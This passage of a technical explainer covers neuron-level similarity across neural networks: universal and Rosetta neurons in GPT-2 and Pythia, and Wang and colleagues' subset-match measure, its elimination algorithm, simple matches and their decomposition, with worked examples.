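| Unigram | Responds to a particular word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Position | Responds to how far into the text a token is | First three layers |
| Previous token | Responds to the token before the current one | Layers 4–6 |
| Syntax | Responds to features such as plurals or negation | No particular depth |
| Prediction | Raises the probability of a set of next tokens | Second half of the model |
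| Suppression | Lowers the probability of a set of next tokens | Last layers |

Other universal neurons respond to topics or contexts, such as places in Canada or medical text. For 18 letters of the alphabet, a universal neuron responds most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Nearly all the universal neurons in later layers affect the next token in one of a few ways, such as raising or lowering the probability of a coherent set of tokens.

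There are fewer distinct recurring functions than universal neurons, because many of these neurons are near-duplicates. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 that respond to the beginning-of-text marker. Duplicates all count as universal because several neurons in one model can share the same best partner in another, as in semi-matching.

The share of universal neurons can also be low even when many neurons agree more weakly across networks. If two networks each have a neuron that responds only to the same word, those neurons will be highly correlated, because nearly all their variance comes from that word. But a neuron that responds to ten things could share five of them with a neuron in another network and still fall below the threshold. Gurnee and colleagues take their result as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a language model does.

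### When universal neurons appear and what removing them does

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* reports the share of universal neurons in five GPT-2 small models at three points in training. The paper uses nearly the same definition, but compares the reference model with one other model at a time and uses 5 million tokens.

| Training completed | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
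|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 50% | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 75% | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At each threshold, more than 80% of the final share was already present at the first checkpoint. Universal neurons therefore appear early, but these data can't show how early, because a quarter of training was over before the first measurement. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure was over 90% in the last two layers, while neurons in layers 2 to 5 were less stable.

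The researchers also set neurons' outputs to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing the universal neurons changed them substantially, especially in the first layer, but removing all the other neurons had little effect. This is surprising because the others make up about 95% of the total, so most of the model's MLP capacity would be contributing little. The comparison also doesn't account for the size of the neurons' outputs. Universal neurons tend to have large weights, so removing one may disturb the model more even if its function is no more important.

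Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They call two neurons in different models Rosetta neurons if each is the other's most correlated neuron. In Pythia-160M, they switched off the 2,672 neurons with such a partner in GPT-2, about 7% of the model's neurons. For comparison, they switched off five random samples of 2,672 other neurons, each spread over the layers in the same way. Removing the Rosetta neurons worsened the model's text prediction far more. The comparison controls for the number and depth of the neurons, but not for the size of their weights.

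### Larger models

Dravid and colleagues searched for Rosetta neurons in language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. Larger models have more of these neurons, but as a smaller share of all their neurons. The number of Rosetta neurons grows roughly as the total number of neurons to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so doubling the total gives 1.4 to 1.6 times as many. Most of the comparisons were between different model families, but the table gives the results for pairs of Pythia models that differ only in their random seed.

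| Parameters | Neurons | Rosetta neurons before training | Rosetta neurons after training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The share for the 160-million-parameter model is nearly seven times the 1.3% that Gurnee and colleagues found in a model of the same family and size. The main reason is probably that a Rosetta pair only has to be mutual, however low its correlation. Gurnee and colleagues had suggested that universality might decline with size, because GPT-2 medium had a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 small. Dravid and colleagues' results support this, but size can't fully explain the earlier figures, because the share of universal neurons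 was three times as high in GPT-2 small as in Pythia-160M, which has the same number of MLP neurons.

Knowing how many mutual pairs arise by chance is especially important when there is no correlation threshold. If the correlations between two models with n neurons each were independent random numbers, about n/2 pairs would be mutual, far more than Dravid and colleagues found even in trained models. Real correlations aren't independent, because neurons in the same model resemble each other, so the chance level has to be measured experimentally. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled one model's inputs so that the two models' responses no longer corresponded, only about 20 to 100 pairs remained.

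Shuffling the inputs destroys the models' shared geometry as well as any match between their neurons. The experiment therefore shows only that the trained models respond to the inputs in related ways. To show that the models' axes are privileged, Dravid and colleagues would also have had to count mutual pairs in a rotated basis.

In their counts for the two largest Pythia models in the table, the number of Rosetta neurons was highest at the earliest trained checkpoint, after 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. The 410-million-parameter model had 9,770 at that point, 3,787 by 21 billion tokens, and about 5,200 from 52 billion onward. The models seem to share many neurons early on and then partly diverge. Kapoor and colleagues saw something similar in the geometry of Pythia-160M, where alignment between seeds peaked at 8 to 10 billion tokens and then levelled off or declined slightly.

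Rosetta neurons also become more selective as models grow, while other neurons do not. Dravid and colleagues used a single Rosetta neuron from a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection of code in six programming languages. It identified them almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98. A non-Rosetta neuron from the same layer that also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 expected from random selection.

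## Finding the largest subsets that represent each other

Wang and colleagues replaced Li and colleagues' clustering with a definition of when two groups of neurons match and an algorithm that finds the largest matching pair. The groups can come from layers of different widths, or from different layers of the two networks, although Wang and colleagues compare only neurons from the same layer.

### Why a group's span stands for its content

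*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) had already treated a neuron as its activation vector and a layer as the span of its neurons' vectors. Its method finds the directions in two layers' spans that correlate best, regardless of which neurons produce them. Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to subsets of a layer's neurons, so which neurons are in the layer matters again.

They chose the span because groups with equal spans can supply the next layer with the same weighted sums. Suppose a later neuron gives weight w_x to each neuron x in one group, and each z_x equals Σ_y m_xy z_y over the neurons y in the other group. The later neuron can then compute the same sum from the other group by giving each neuron y the weight Σ_x w_x m_xy. For example, the earlier vectors p = (1, 0, 1) and q = (0, 1, 1) have the same span as (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 3). A neuron that computes 2p + 3q = (2,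 3, 5) from the first pair can get the same result by adding the two vectors in the second pair.

The argument justifies slightly more matches than the definition allows. A later neuron's bias can absorb a constant, and Wang and colleagues say that groups related by an affine map learn essentially the same thing. But a span contains a constant vector only if some linear combination of the neurons' activation vectors produces one. For example, the earlier neurons u and v = 2u + 1 have activation vectors (0, 1, 2, 5) and (1, 3, 5, 11). Neuron v could replace u without any loss to the next layer, but v lies 11% of its length away from the span of u, so the two don't match at a tolerance of 10%. Adding a vector of ones to both spans would remove the discrepancy.

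### The definition

Let S be a subset of the neurons in layer X, and T a subset of those in layer Y. For a tolerance ε of at least 0 and less than 1, S and T form a subset match if

dist(z_x, span(T)) ≤ ε‖z_x‖ for every x in S, and

dist(z_y, span(S)) ≤ ε‖z_y‖ for every y in T.

Wang and colleagues call this an ε-approximate match. The two subsets must represent each other because enlarging T never makes the first condition harder to meet. With that condition alone, a single neuron p could count as a match for a layer of hundreds of neurons if p lay in their span.

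At ε = 0, the two conditions mean that the spans are equal, since each must contain the other. *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* (Johnson, 2019) bases an objection to the measure on this exact version. If no neuron in either layer is a linear combination of others in its layer, exactly matching subsets must have the same number of neurons, although approximately matching subsets can differ in size.

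Multiplying a neuron's output by 10 multiplies both sides of its inequality by 10 and doesn't change any of the spans, so scale has no effect. The order of the neurons has no effect either. A tolerance of 1 would be useless because every neuron would satisfy the inequality. Every span contains the zero vector, so no vector is further from a span than its own length.

A neuron that outputs zero on every input always meets its condition, since both sides are zero. If a tenth of the neurons in each layer never respond, at least a tenth of all the neurons will count as matched. Removing such neurons first would be sensible.

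### What a tolerance means in variance explained

Let p be the point of a span nearest to the activation vector z, and r = z − p the gap between them. The gap is perpendicular to the span, so by Pythagoras ‖z‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖r‖². The share of z's squared length that the span accounts for is

R² = 1 − ‖r‖²/‖z‖².

A relative error of at most ε therefore means an R² of at least 1 − ε². The last column of the table shows how strongly a neuron with a mean of zero would have to correlate with a single partner to reach the same R².

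| ε | Minimum R² | Correlation needed with a single partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Li and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 corresponds to the last row, so even ε = 0.5 requires a much better prediction than they did. But many neurons can contribute to the prediction here, though even that may not be enough. Li and colleagues' dense map for conv1 can use all 96 neurons of the other network, yet it seems to leave about a third of the variance unexplained, which is a relative error of about 0.58. A neuron predicted that well would fail at ε = 0.5.

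Kornblith and colleagues use the same formula to score the prediction of a whole layer, but they first subtract each neuron's mean. Wang and colleagues' definition does not, so R² here measures explained squared length rather than explained variance. If a neuron's mean is twice its standard deviation, the mean accounts for 80% of its squared length. A constant vector then predicts the neuron with a relative error of 0.45, which is within the threshold of ε = 0.5 even though the vector explains none of the variation between inputs. For a neuron that gives the same output on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest, the mean accounts for only 1% of the squared length. Not subtracting the mean therefore matters most for neurons that are active on most inputs.

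### Why there is a single largest match

Two layers of 64 neurons each have 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) pairs of subsets, far too many to check. Fortunately, the union of two subset matches is always a subset match.

To prove this, suppose S₁ matches T₁ and S₂ matches T₂ at the same tolerance ε. Any neuron x in S₁ lies within relative error ε of the span of T₁. The span of T₁ ∪ T₂ contains the span of T₁, so x also lies within relative error ε of the larger span. The same reasoning applies to the neurons in S₂, T₁ and T₂, so S₁ ∪ S₂ matches T₁ ∪ T₂.

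Since the layers have finitely many subsets, we can take the union of all their subset matches. This union is also a subset match, and it contains every other one. Wang and colleagues call it the maximum match. It is unique, because two maximum matches would contain each other. One-to-one matching may not have a unique solution, because several pairings can tie for the highest total correlation. The maximum match may be empty, since two empty subsets satisfy the definition.

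Raising the tolerance ε cannot shrink the maximum match, because any two subsets that match at ε = 0.2 also match at ε = 0.3.

### Deleting neurons until the rest match

Wang and colleagues' algorithm finds the maximum match by elimination:

1. Start with S = X and T = Y, so that both subsets contain every neuron in their layer.
2. Delete from S every neuron whose distance to the span of T is more than ε times its length.
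3. Delete from T every neuron whose distance to the span of the remaining S is more than ε times its length.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to delete.

The algorithm never deletes a neuron that belongs to the maximum match. At the start, S and T contain the whole maximum match. As long as they do, the match's neurons in T are enough to represent each of its neurons in S within the tolerance, so the algorithm keeps those neurons in S. The same holds with S and T swapped.

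When the deletions stop, every neuron left in S or T is within the tolerance of the other subset's span, so the two subsets match. They also contain the maximum match, and no match is larger, so they are the maximum match.

This algorithm never restores a deleted neuron, and it doesn't need to, because the spans only shrink as it runs. A neuron that fails the test against the current span would also fail against every later one, so the order of the deletions doesn't affect the result. Li and colleagues' clustering, by contrast, could go wrong because it never undid an early join.

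The algorithm is also fast. Every round except the last deletes at least one neuron, so two layers of 64 neurons need at most 129 rounds. The other subset stays fixed within each step, so all the distances can be calculated from a single set of perpendicular axes for its span. With n neurons per layer and d inputs, a round takes roughly dn² operations and the whole run at most roughly dn³.

Wang and colleagues' printed pseudocode needs two corrections. First, it compares each distance with ε instead of ε times the length of the neuron's activation vector, which is right only if every vector has length 1. Otherwise, at ε = 0.5, a vector of length 100 would have to be predicted to within 0.5% of its length, while one of length 0.4 would pass whatever the other layer contained. Scaling all nonzero vectors to length 1 beforehand fixes this without changing any span or relative error.

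The pseudocode also skips step 3 if step 2 deleted nothing. This is harmless in later rounds, but in the first round the algorithm can stop before testing Y. Wang and colleagues' prose description and proof both use the correct rule, which is to continue until every neuron in both subsets passes.

### A worked example

Let S\* and T\* be the two halves of the maximum match. Wang and colleagues define the maximum matching similarity as the share of all neurons that belong to it:

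s(ε) = (|S\*| + |T\*|) / (|X| + |Y|),

where the bars denote the number of neurons.

Suppose e₁, e₂ and e₃ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Layer X has three neurons, with activation vectors e₁, e₂ and e₃. Layer Y has two, with activation vectors e₁ and e₂ + e₃. Take ε = 0.5.

| Step | Neurons tested | Tested against the span of | Relative errors | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e₁, e₂, e₃ in X | e₁, e₂ + e₃ | 0, 0.71, 0.71 | e₂, e₃ |
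| 2 | e₁, e₂ + e₃ in Y | e₁ | 0, 1 | e₂ + e₃ |
| 3 | e₁ in X | e₁ | 0 | none |

The point nearest to e₂ in the span of Y is (e₂ + e₃)/2, at a distance of 1/√2, or about 0.71. e₃ is equally far from the span, so both fail. Once they are deleted, only e₁ is left in X. It is orthogonal to e₂ + e₃, so e₂ + e₃ fails too. Only the two copies of e₁ remain, so s = 2/5.

The result is the same for every tolerance below 1/√2 (about 0.71). At or above that value, all five neurons pass and s rises to 1. With the layers swapped, the uncorrected pseudocode would also return all five neurons at ε = 0.5. It would delete nothing in its first step and stop, because e₁ and e₂ + e₃ both lie in the span of the larger layer.

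### Mutual representation is stricter than prediction

At the start of this run, X could predict e₂ + e₃ perfectly. The algorithm still deleted e₂ + e₃ because Y could not represent the neurons needed for the prediction. Other measures give the same two layers higher scores. All the scores in the table use the activation vectors without subtracting their means.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| R² for predicting Y from X | 1 |
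| R² for predicting X from Y | 0.67 |
| Soft matching | 0.69 |
| Maximum matching similarity at ε = 0.5 | 0.40 |

The last score is a share of neurons and the others are averages, so their exact sizes aren't comparable. But the first and last rows measure different things. The prediction is perfect because X contains everything in Y. The two layers still carry different information. A later neuron in the first network can respond to the difference between e₂ and e₃, which no later neuron in the second network can recover by a linear combination. A match between {e₂, e₃} and {e₂ + e₃} would hide this loss.

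s(ε) can therefore be low even when one network contains everything in the other. One can check for this by counting the neurons that pass when each is tested against the whole other layer. In the example, three of the five pass: both copies of e₁, and e₂ + e₃. This share is never lower than s(ε), and the difference is the share of neurons that the algorithm deleted only because it had already deleted others.

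### Dependence on the neurons' axes

An invertible linear map preserves the span of a whole layer, but it can change the spans of the layer's subsets, and so change the maximum matching similarity. Suppose we replace e₂ and e₃ in X with e₂ + e₃ and e₂ − e₃. The span of X stays the same, but e₂ + e₃ now has an exact counterpart in Y, so the algorithm deletes only e₂ − e₃ and s rises from 2/5 to 4/5. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) incorrectly lists the measure as invariant to invertible linear maps, on the grounds that they leave the subspaces unaltered.

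The measure does not depend on the axes when the two whole layers have the same span, because every neuron then lies in the span of the other layer and s(0) = 1. A layer and a randomly rotated copy of it therefore get a perfect score, even if no neuron in one resembles any single neuron in the other. To detect this, Wang and colleagues also break the maximum match into simple matches, the smallest matches from which it can be assembled.

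### How the tolerance and the inputs affect the score

A reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper asked how to interpret the sizes of ε and the similarity score. Converting ε into R² partly answers this, but a small change in ε can change s(ε) abruptly. Suppose X has 100 perpendicular neurons of equal length, and Y has 99 neurons that span the part of X's span perpendicular to the sum of X's neurons. X predicts every neuron in Y exactly, and Y predicts every neuron in X with a relative error of 0.1, or an R² of 0.99. At ε = 0.1 all 199 neurons match. At ε = 0.09 the algorithm deletes all of X and then all of Y, so s falls from 1 to 0. A score at a single tolerance could therefore be misleading, and Wang and colleagues sensibly report several.

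The relative error also depends on the number of inputs, d. A layer whose neurons span n dimensions accounts on average for n/d of the squared length of a random vector with one entry per input, so the relative error is about √(1 − n/d). The table applies this formula to two unrelated layers of 512 neurons with random activation vectors.

| Inputs | Typical relative error | s(0.5) |
|---|---|---|
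| 512 | 0 | 1 |
| 600 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 800 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 | 0 |

With 600 inputs, every neuron appears to match at ε = 0.5, even though the layers have nothing in common. These chance matches are no longer a concern with 10,000 inputs.

Finally, s(ε) counts neurons, so duplicates can inflate it. Suppose X consists of 96 copies of one neuron, and Y has one copy of the same neuron and 95 others perpendicular to it. The maximum match contains all of X and one neuron from Y, so s is 97/192, or about 0.51, even though the two layers share only one dimension. Reporting the matched share of each layer separately, 100% for X and about 1% for Y, would reveal the imbalance.

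## Breaking a match into its smallest parts

Wang and colleagues break the maximum match into simple matches to find how its neurons depend on each other, which can't be determined from its size alone. If the match contains 100 neurons from each layer, they may form 100 separate pairs, each of which would match on its own, or one block, in which it takes all 100 neurons of one layer to represent any neuron of the other. The maximum matching similarity is the same either way, but an explanation of a single neuron carries over to the other network only if the neurons form pairs.

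### Simple matches and the Decomposition Theorem

A simple match is a non-empty subset match that is not a union of smaller subset matches. The smaller matches may overlap, but each must leave out at least one neuron.

By the Decomposition Theorem, every non-empty match is a union of simple matches. The proof is by induction on the number of neurons in the match. The smallest non-empty matches contain no smaller ones, so they are simple. Now take a larger match and assume the theorem holds for all matches with fewer neurons. If the larger match is simple, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, it is by definition a union of smaller matches. Each of these is a union of simple matches, so the larger match is too.

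Wang and colleagues regard many one-to-one simple matches as evidence that two networks are very similar at the level of neurons. If all the simple matches are large, they think it reasonable to say that the networks learned different representations, "at least in details". A neuron that never responds forms a small but meaningless simple match without any partner, which is another reason to remove such neurons first.

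A reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper asked what the very small simple matches represent. The reviewer suggested finding the combination of a match's neurons that varies most across images, then sorting the images by that combination's value to see what it responds to.

### A match inside another match

Wang and colleagues give an example with two neurons in each layer:

- x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1)
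- y₁ = (1, 0) and y₂ = (1, 1)

The neurons x₁ and y₁ are identical, so {x₁} matches {y₁}. The two whole layers also match, because y₂ = x₁ + x₂ and x₂ = y₂ − y₁. But {x₂} does not match {y₂}, because the two vectors are 45° apart and predicting either from the other gives a relative error of 0.71. At any tolerance below 0.71, the only non-empty matches are {x₁} with {y₁} and one whole layer with the other.

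Both matches are simple. The larger one contains the smaller one, but it is not a union of smaller matches because no smaller match includes x₂ or y₂. Removing the smaller match from the larger leaves {x₂} and {y₂}, which do not form a match.

Simple matches can therefore overlap. Here their sizes add up to six, although there are only four neurons. The nesting also shows a one-way dependence, in which x₁ has a match without x₂ but every match containing x₂ also contains x₁.

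### Exact matches

Simple matches are easiest to understand when the tolerance is zero and no neuron in either layer is a linear combination of the others in its layer. Wang and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the intersection of two matches is also a match.

Suppose S₁ matches T₁ and S₂ matches T₂. The neurons in X are linearly independent, so a vector in both span(S₁) and span(S₂) is a linear combination of them in only one way. That combination uses only neurons that are in both S₁ and S₂, so span(S₁ ∩ S₂) = span(S₁) ∩ span(S₂). Likewise, span(T₁ ∩ T₂) = span(T₁) ∩ span(T₂). Since span(S₁) = span(T₁) and span(S₂) = span(T₂), the two intersections of spans are equal, so S₁ ∩ S₂ matches T₁ ∩ T₂.

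Every neuron v in the maximum match therefore has a single smallest match, the intersection of all the matches that contain v. Wang and colleagues call it the v-minimum match. They show that the simple matches are exactly these minimum matches, so there are at most as many simple matches as matched neurons. For exact matches between independent neurons, the limit is half that, because each match contains equal numbers of neurons from the two layers and so every simple match is the minimum match of some neuron in X. If the maximum match contains 100 neurons from each layer, it has at most 100 simple matches.

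In this case the coefficients alone determine the minimum matches. Each matched neuron in Y is a combination of the matched neurons in X. The matrix of coefficients is invertible, so we can pair each neuron in Y with a different neuron in X that has a nonzero coefficient in its combination. To find the minimum match of a neuron y, we start with y, add every neuron in X that its combination uses, add the partners of those neurons in Y, and repeat for each new neuron in Y until there is nothing left to add. In the example, y₁ uses only its partner x₁, so its minimum match contains just those two neurons. The combination for y₂ uses x₁ and x₂, and the partner of x₁ is y₁, so the minimum match of y₂ contains all four neurons. If Y is a random rotation of X, every neuron in Y uses every neuron in X, so the only simple match consists of both entire layers.

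The decomposition is also unique here if we leave out simple matches that lie inside others. Suppose a match has two such decompositions. Any part A of the first is the minimum match of some neuron v, and v belongs to some part B of the second, so A lies inside B. Likewise, B lies inside some part of the first. That part must be A, since no part lies inside another, so A = B.

Without linear independence these results fail. Wang and colleagues use three neurons per layer, all in one plane:

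| Neuron | In X | In Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

Neurons 1 and 2 of each layer span the plane, so {x₁, x₂} matches {y₁, y₂}. Similarly, {x₁, x₃} matches {y₁, y₃}. The intersection of these matches, {x₁} with {y₁}, is not a match because the two vectors are perpendicular. The layers therefore have at least two decompositions: {x₁, x₂} with {y₁, y₂} plus the pair x₃ and y₃, or {x₁, x₃} with {y₁, y₃} plus the pair x₂ and y₂.

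Duplicate neurons cause a similar problem. If two layers each have ten copies of the same neuron, each copy in one layer forms a simple match with each copy in the other. These 20 neurons produce 100 simple matches, all with the same span.

### When the match is only approximate

Exact matches are mainly useful as a guide, since the neurons of two separately trained networks will hardly ever have exactly the same span. Once we allow some error, the intersection of two matches may not be a match, even if the neurons in each layer are perpendicular.

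A small case of a construction by Wang and colleagues shows why. Let the four neurons in X be the coordinate axes, x₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0) and so on. The neurons in Y are nearly the same:

- y₁ = (0.93, −0.21, −0.21, −0.21)
- y₂ = (0.21, 0.93, 0.21, −0.21)
- y₃ = (0.21, −0.21, 0.93, 0.21)
- y₄ = (0.21, 0.21, −0.21, 0.93)

Each y is close to the x with the same number, and the remaining difference is spread evenly over the other three axes. Each pair added to a match therefore removes some of the error.

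| Pairs in the match | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error of each neuron | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |

At ε = 0.3, any two of the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) match when taken together, but no pair matches alone. For example, {x₁, x₂} matches {y₁, y₂} and {x₁, x₃} matches {y₁, y₃}, but their intersection, {x₁} with {y₁}, has too large an error. So x₁ has no single smallest match. It has three minimal matches, each combining (x₁, y₁) with one of the other pairs, and none of them contains a smaller match that includes x₁.

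Wang and colleagues call a match v-minimal if it contains the neuron v and no smaller match inside it does. They prove that, at any tolerance, every v-minimal match is simple, meaning it is not a union of smaller matches, and every simple match is v-minimal for some neuron v. If a v-minimal match were a union of smaller matches, one of them would contain v, which contradicts the definition of v-minimal. Conversely, for each neuron v in a simple match, take a match inside it that contains v and has the fewest neurons. The union of these matches is the whole simple match. By the definition of simple, they can't all be smaller than it, so at least one of them is the simple match itself.

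To find all the simple matches this way, we have to search from the neurons of both layers. Suppose X consists of two perpendicular neurons, a and b, and Y consists of copies of both and a third neuron c, whose relative error from the span of a and b is exactly ε. Searching from a and b finds only the two matches that pair each neuron with its copy. The match of all five neurons is also simple, but it is minimal only for c, so we have to search from c to find it.

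### Shrinking a match around one neuron

Wang and colleagues' Algorithm 2 finds one v-minimal match. It repeatedly uses the elimination procedure that finds the maximum match:

1. Start with the maximum match of the two layers. If it doesn't contain v, stop, because no match does.
2. Remove a neuron u that you have not tried before, and find the maximum match among the remaining neurons.
3. If this smaller match still contains v, keep it. Otherwise, go back to the match you had before removing u.
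4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until you have tried every neuron that is still in the match.

The algorithm needs to try removing each neuron only once. If removing u loses v, every match inside the current one that contains v also contains u. Later matches all lie inside the current one, so removing u from any of them would also lose v. When the algorithm finishes, removing any remaining neuron would lose v, so no smaller match inside the final one contains v. For two layers of 64 neurons, the algorithm runs the elimination procedure at most 129 times.

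In the example with two neurons in each layer, suppose v is x₁ and the algorithm first removes x₂. The elimination procedure then deletes y₂, since x₁ cannot represent it, and leaves {x₁} with {y₁}. This match cannot shrink further. If v is x₂ instead, removing x₁ eliminates every neuron, because x₂ alone can represent neither y₁ nor y₂. Removing y₁ also eliminates every neuron, and removing y₂ leaves only {x₁} with {y₁}. No removal leaves a match containing x₂, so the algorithm returns both whole layers.

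Here, after removing x₁, the uncorrected elimination procedure would find that y₁ and y₂ can represent x₂ and stop without checking whether x₂ can represent them. It would keep {x₂} with {y₁, y₂}, which is not a match.

When v has several minimal matches, the one the algorithm returns depends on the order in which it tries removing neurons, and it may not be the one with the fewest neurons. Suppose X contains (1, 1) and (1, −1), while Y contains (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The neuron (1, 1) in X forms a one-to-one match with the identical neuron in Y. But if the algorithm tries removing that neuron from Y first, the remaining four neurons still match. It cannot shrink this match any further, so it returns four neurons instead of two. Running the algorithm only once per neuron can therefore overestimate the size of the smallest matches.

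### Listing every minimal match

Algorithm 3 finds all the minimal matches of v. After finding some of them, it picks one neuron from each, removes the picked neurons from the two layers, and runs Algorithm 2 on the rest. Any match this finds must be new, because every earlier match is now missing at least one neuron. If it finds nothing, Algorithm 3 picks a different set of neurons to remove, and it stops when no such set leads to a new match.

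To see that the list is complete, suppose Algorithm 3 stops without finding a minimal match M. No match on the list lies inside M, since M is minimal and they all contain v, so each has at least one neuron outside M. Removing those neurons leaves M intact, so Algorithm 2 would have found a match for that selection, and Algorithm 3 would not have stopped.

In the example with four pairs, x₁ has three minimal matches of four neurons each. After finding all three, the algorithm must check 4³ = 64 selections before it can stop. With ten minimal matches of 20 neurons each, it would have to check 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³. Wang and colleagues give the running time as L^O(N_v), where N_v is the number of minimal matches of v and L is the size of the input, the total number of neurons times the number of inputs d. If N_v is at most 1, as it is for exact matches between independent neurons, the running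 time is polynomial. As N_v grows, the algorithm quickly becomes impractical.

### Two layers with too many simple matches

The number of simple matches can itself be enormous. Wang and colleagues extend the example with four pairs to n pairs, where n is a power of 2, for any tolerance above 0 and below 1/3. The neurons in each layer are again perpendicular and have length 1. With δ = √(2ε²/n), each y has a dot product of √(1 − (n − 1)δ²) with its own partner and ±δ with every other x. When a match contains k pairs, the squared relative error of each neuron is

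(n − k)δ² = 2ε²(n − k)/n,

which is at most ε² if k is at least n/2. Any half of the pairs therefore form a simple match, and the number of simple matches is the number of ways to choose n/2 pairs from n. For n = 4 this is 6, and for n = 64 it is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸. No algorithm could list them all in a reasonable time.

This construction also shows that two layers can have similar representations even when their simple matches are large. With 64 pairs and ε = 0.3, each neuron has a dot product of 0.91 with its partner and about 0.05 in absolute value with every other neuron in the other layer. Most researchers would say these layers contain nearly the same neurons. Yet every simple match contains 32 neurons from each layer, because the relative error of a single pair is 0.42. If we raise the tolerance to 0.43, the layers split into 64 one-to-one simple matches. The sizes of simple matches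 are therefore hard to interpret without trying several tolerances.

Under a random rotation, by contrast, the matches stay large over a wide range of tolerances. Suppose one layer has 100 perpendicular neurons of equal length and the other layer is a random rotation of them. Each neuron then depends about equally on all 100 neurons in the other layer. Leaving out ten of those 100 gives a typical relative error of √0.1, or about 0.32, so simple matches at ε = 0.3 contain roughly 90 neurons or more from each layer. Many different sets of neurons can form such matches, so listing them is also impractical.

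Wang and colleagues' other construction uses linearly dependent neurons to produce too many simple matches, even at zero tolerance. It starts with 20 hyperplanes (subspaces with one dimension less than the whole space) in general position in a 22-dimensional space. For each pair of hyperplanes, it places one random vector from each layer in the subspace where the other 18 meet. There are 190 pairs, so each layer gets 190 neurons.

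For any four of the hyperplanes, the other 16 meet in a six-dimensional subspace, which contains the vectors for the six pairs among the four. Each layer therefore has six random vectors in this subspace, enough to span it, and these 12 neurons form a simple match. There are 4,845 ways to choose four hyperplanes from 20. A similar arrangement in 29 dimensions, where each match corresponds to six hyperplanes, gives 38,760 simple matches with the same number of neurons. With larger groups of hyperplanes and enough dimensions, the number of simple matches can grow faster than any fixed power of the number of neurons. Unlike the matches between duplicates, these matches all have different spans.

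This arrangement is much more contrived than the one with nearly identical pairs. It needs layers whose neurons span far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, and vectors that lie exactly where the hyperplanes meet.

### Conditions that make the search fast

Wang and colleagues give two conditions that together guarantee at most one minimal match per neuron, so that Algorithm 3 finds all the simple matches in polynomial time.

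- Strong linear independence: no neuron has a zero activation vector, and the spans of any two non-overlapping groups of neurons in the same layer are at least an angle θ apart.
- Stability: when we predict a neuron from any subset of the other layer, its relative error is never greater than ε and at most λε, where λ = 1 + 2/sin θ.

Stability means that every prediction is either within the tolerance or clearly outside it. The proof shows that intersections of matches are also matches. Suppose x has length 1 and belongs to two matches, whose neurons in Y are T₁ and T₂. Both subsets predict x within ε, so their predictions differ by at most 2ε. The part of T₁'s prediction that comes from neurons outside T₂ lies within 2ε of the span of T₂ and makes an angle of at least θ with it, so its length is at most 2ε/sin θ. Dropping this part leaves a prediction that uses only neurons in T₁ ∩ T₂ and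 has an error of at most ε + 2ε/sin θ = λε. By stability, the best prediction from T₁ ∩ T₂ cannot have an error between ε and λε, so its error is at most ε. The same argument works for neurons in Y.

Each construction satisfies one condition and violates the other, so neither condition is enough alone. The neurons on the hyperplanes satisfy stability, which holds automatically at ε = 0, but they are not linearly independent. The nearly identical pairs are perpendicular within each layer, and so linearly independent, but they violate stability because their errors fall gradually as the match grows, leaving some just above the tolerance.

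The conditions are probably too strict to help in trained networks. Stability has to hold for every subset of the other layer, including the empty one, which gives every neuron a relative error of 1. So λε must be less than 1, which limits the tolerance.

| Smallest angle θ | λ | Tolerance must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 3 | 0.33 |
| 30° | 5 | 0.20 |
| 10° | 12.5 | 0.08 |

The guarantee does not apply at ε = 0.5, even when the neurons are perpendicular. If the rest of a layer can predict just one of its neurons with an R² of 0.99, the sine of θ is at most 0.1, and the guarantee requires a tolerance below 0.05.

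Neurons that mix many others also tend to violate stability. Suppose a neuron in one layer is an equal mixture of m perpendicular neurons in the other. Leaving out one of the m gives a relative error of 1/√m, which must be greater than 3ε for stability. The mixture can therefore include at most 11 neurons at ε = 0.1 and at most two at ε = 0.2.

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used a method that needs less computation than Algorithm 3. They ran a randomized version of Algorithm 2 several times for every neuron, removed duplicate results, and used the remaining matches to estimate how large simple matches are. Repeating the search reduces the chance of missing a small match, but the matches found may still be only a tiny sample if the layers have very many simple matches.

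## How much of a convolutional network matches

Wang and colleagues ran both searches on pairs of trained image classifiers. They found that in most convolutional layers, only a small share of the neurons belongs to the maximum match. Even where many neurons match, they mostly match in large groups.

### Networks and activations

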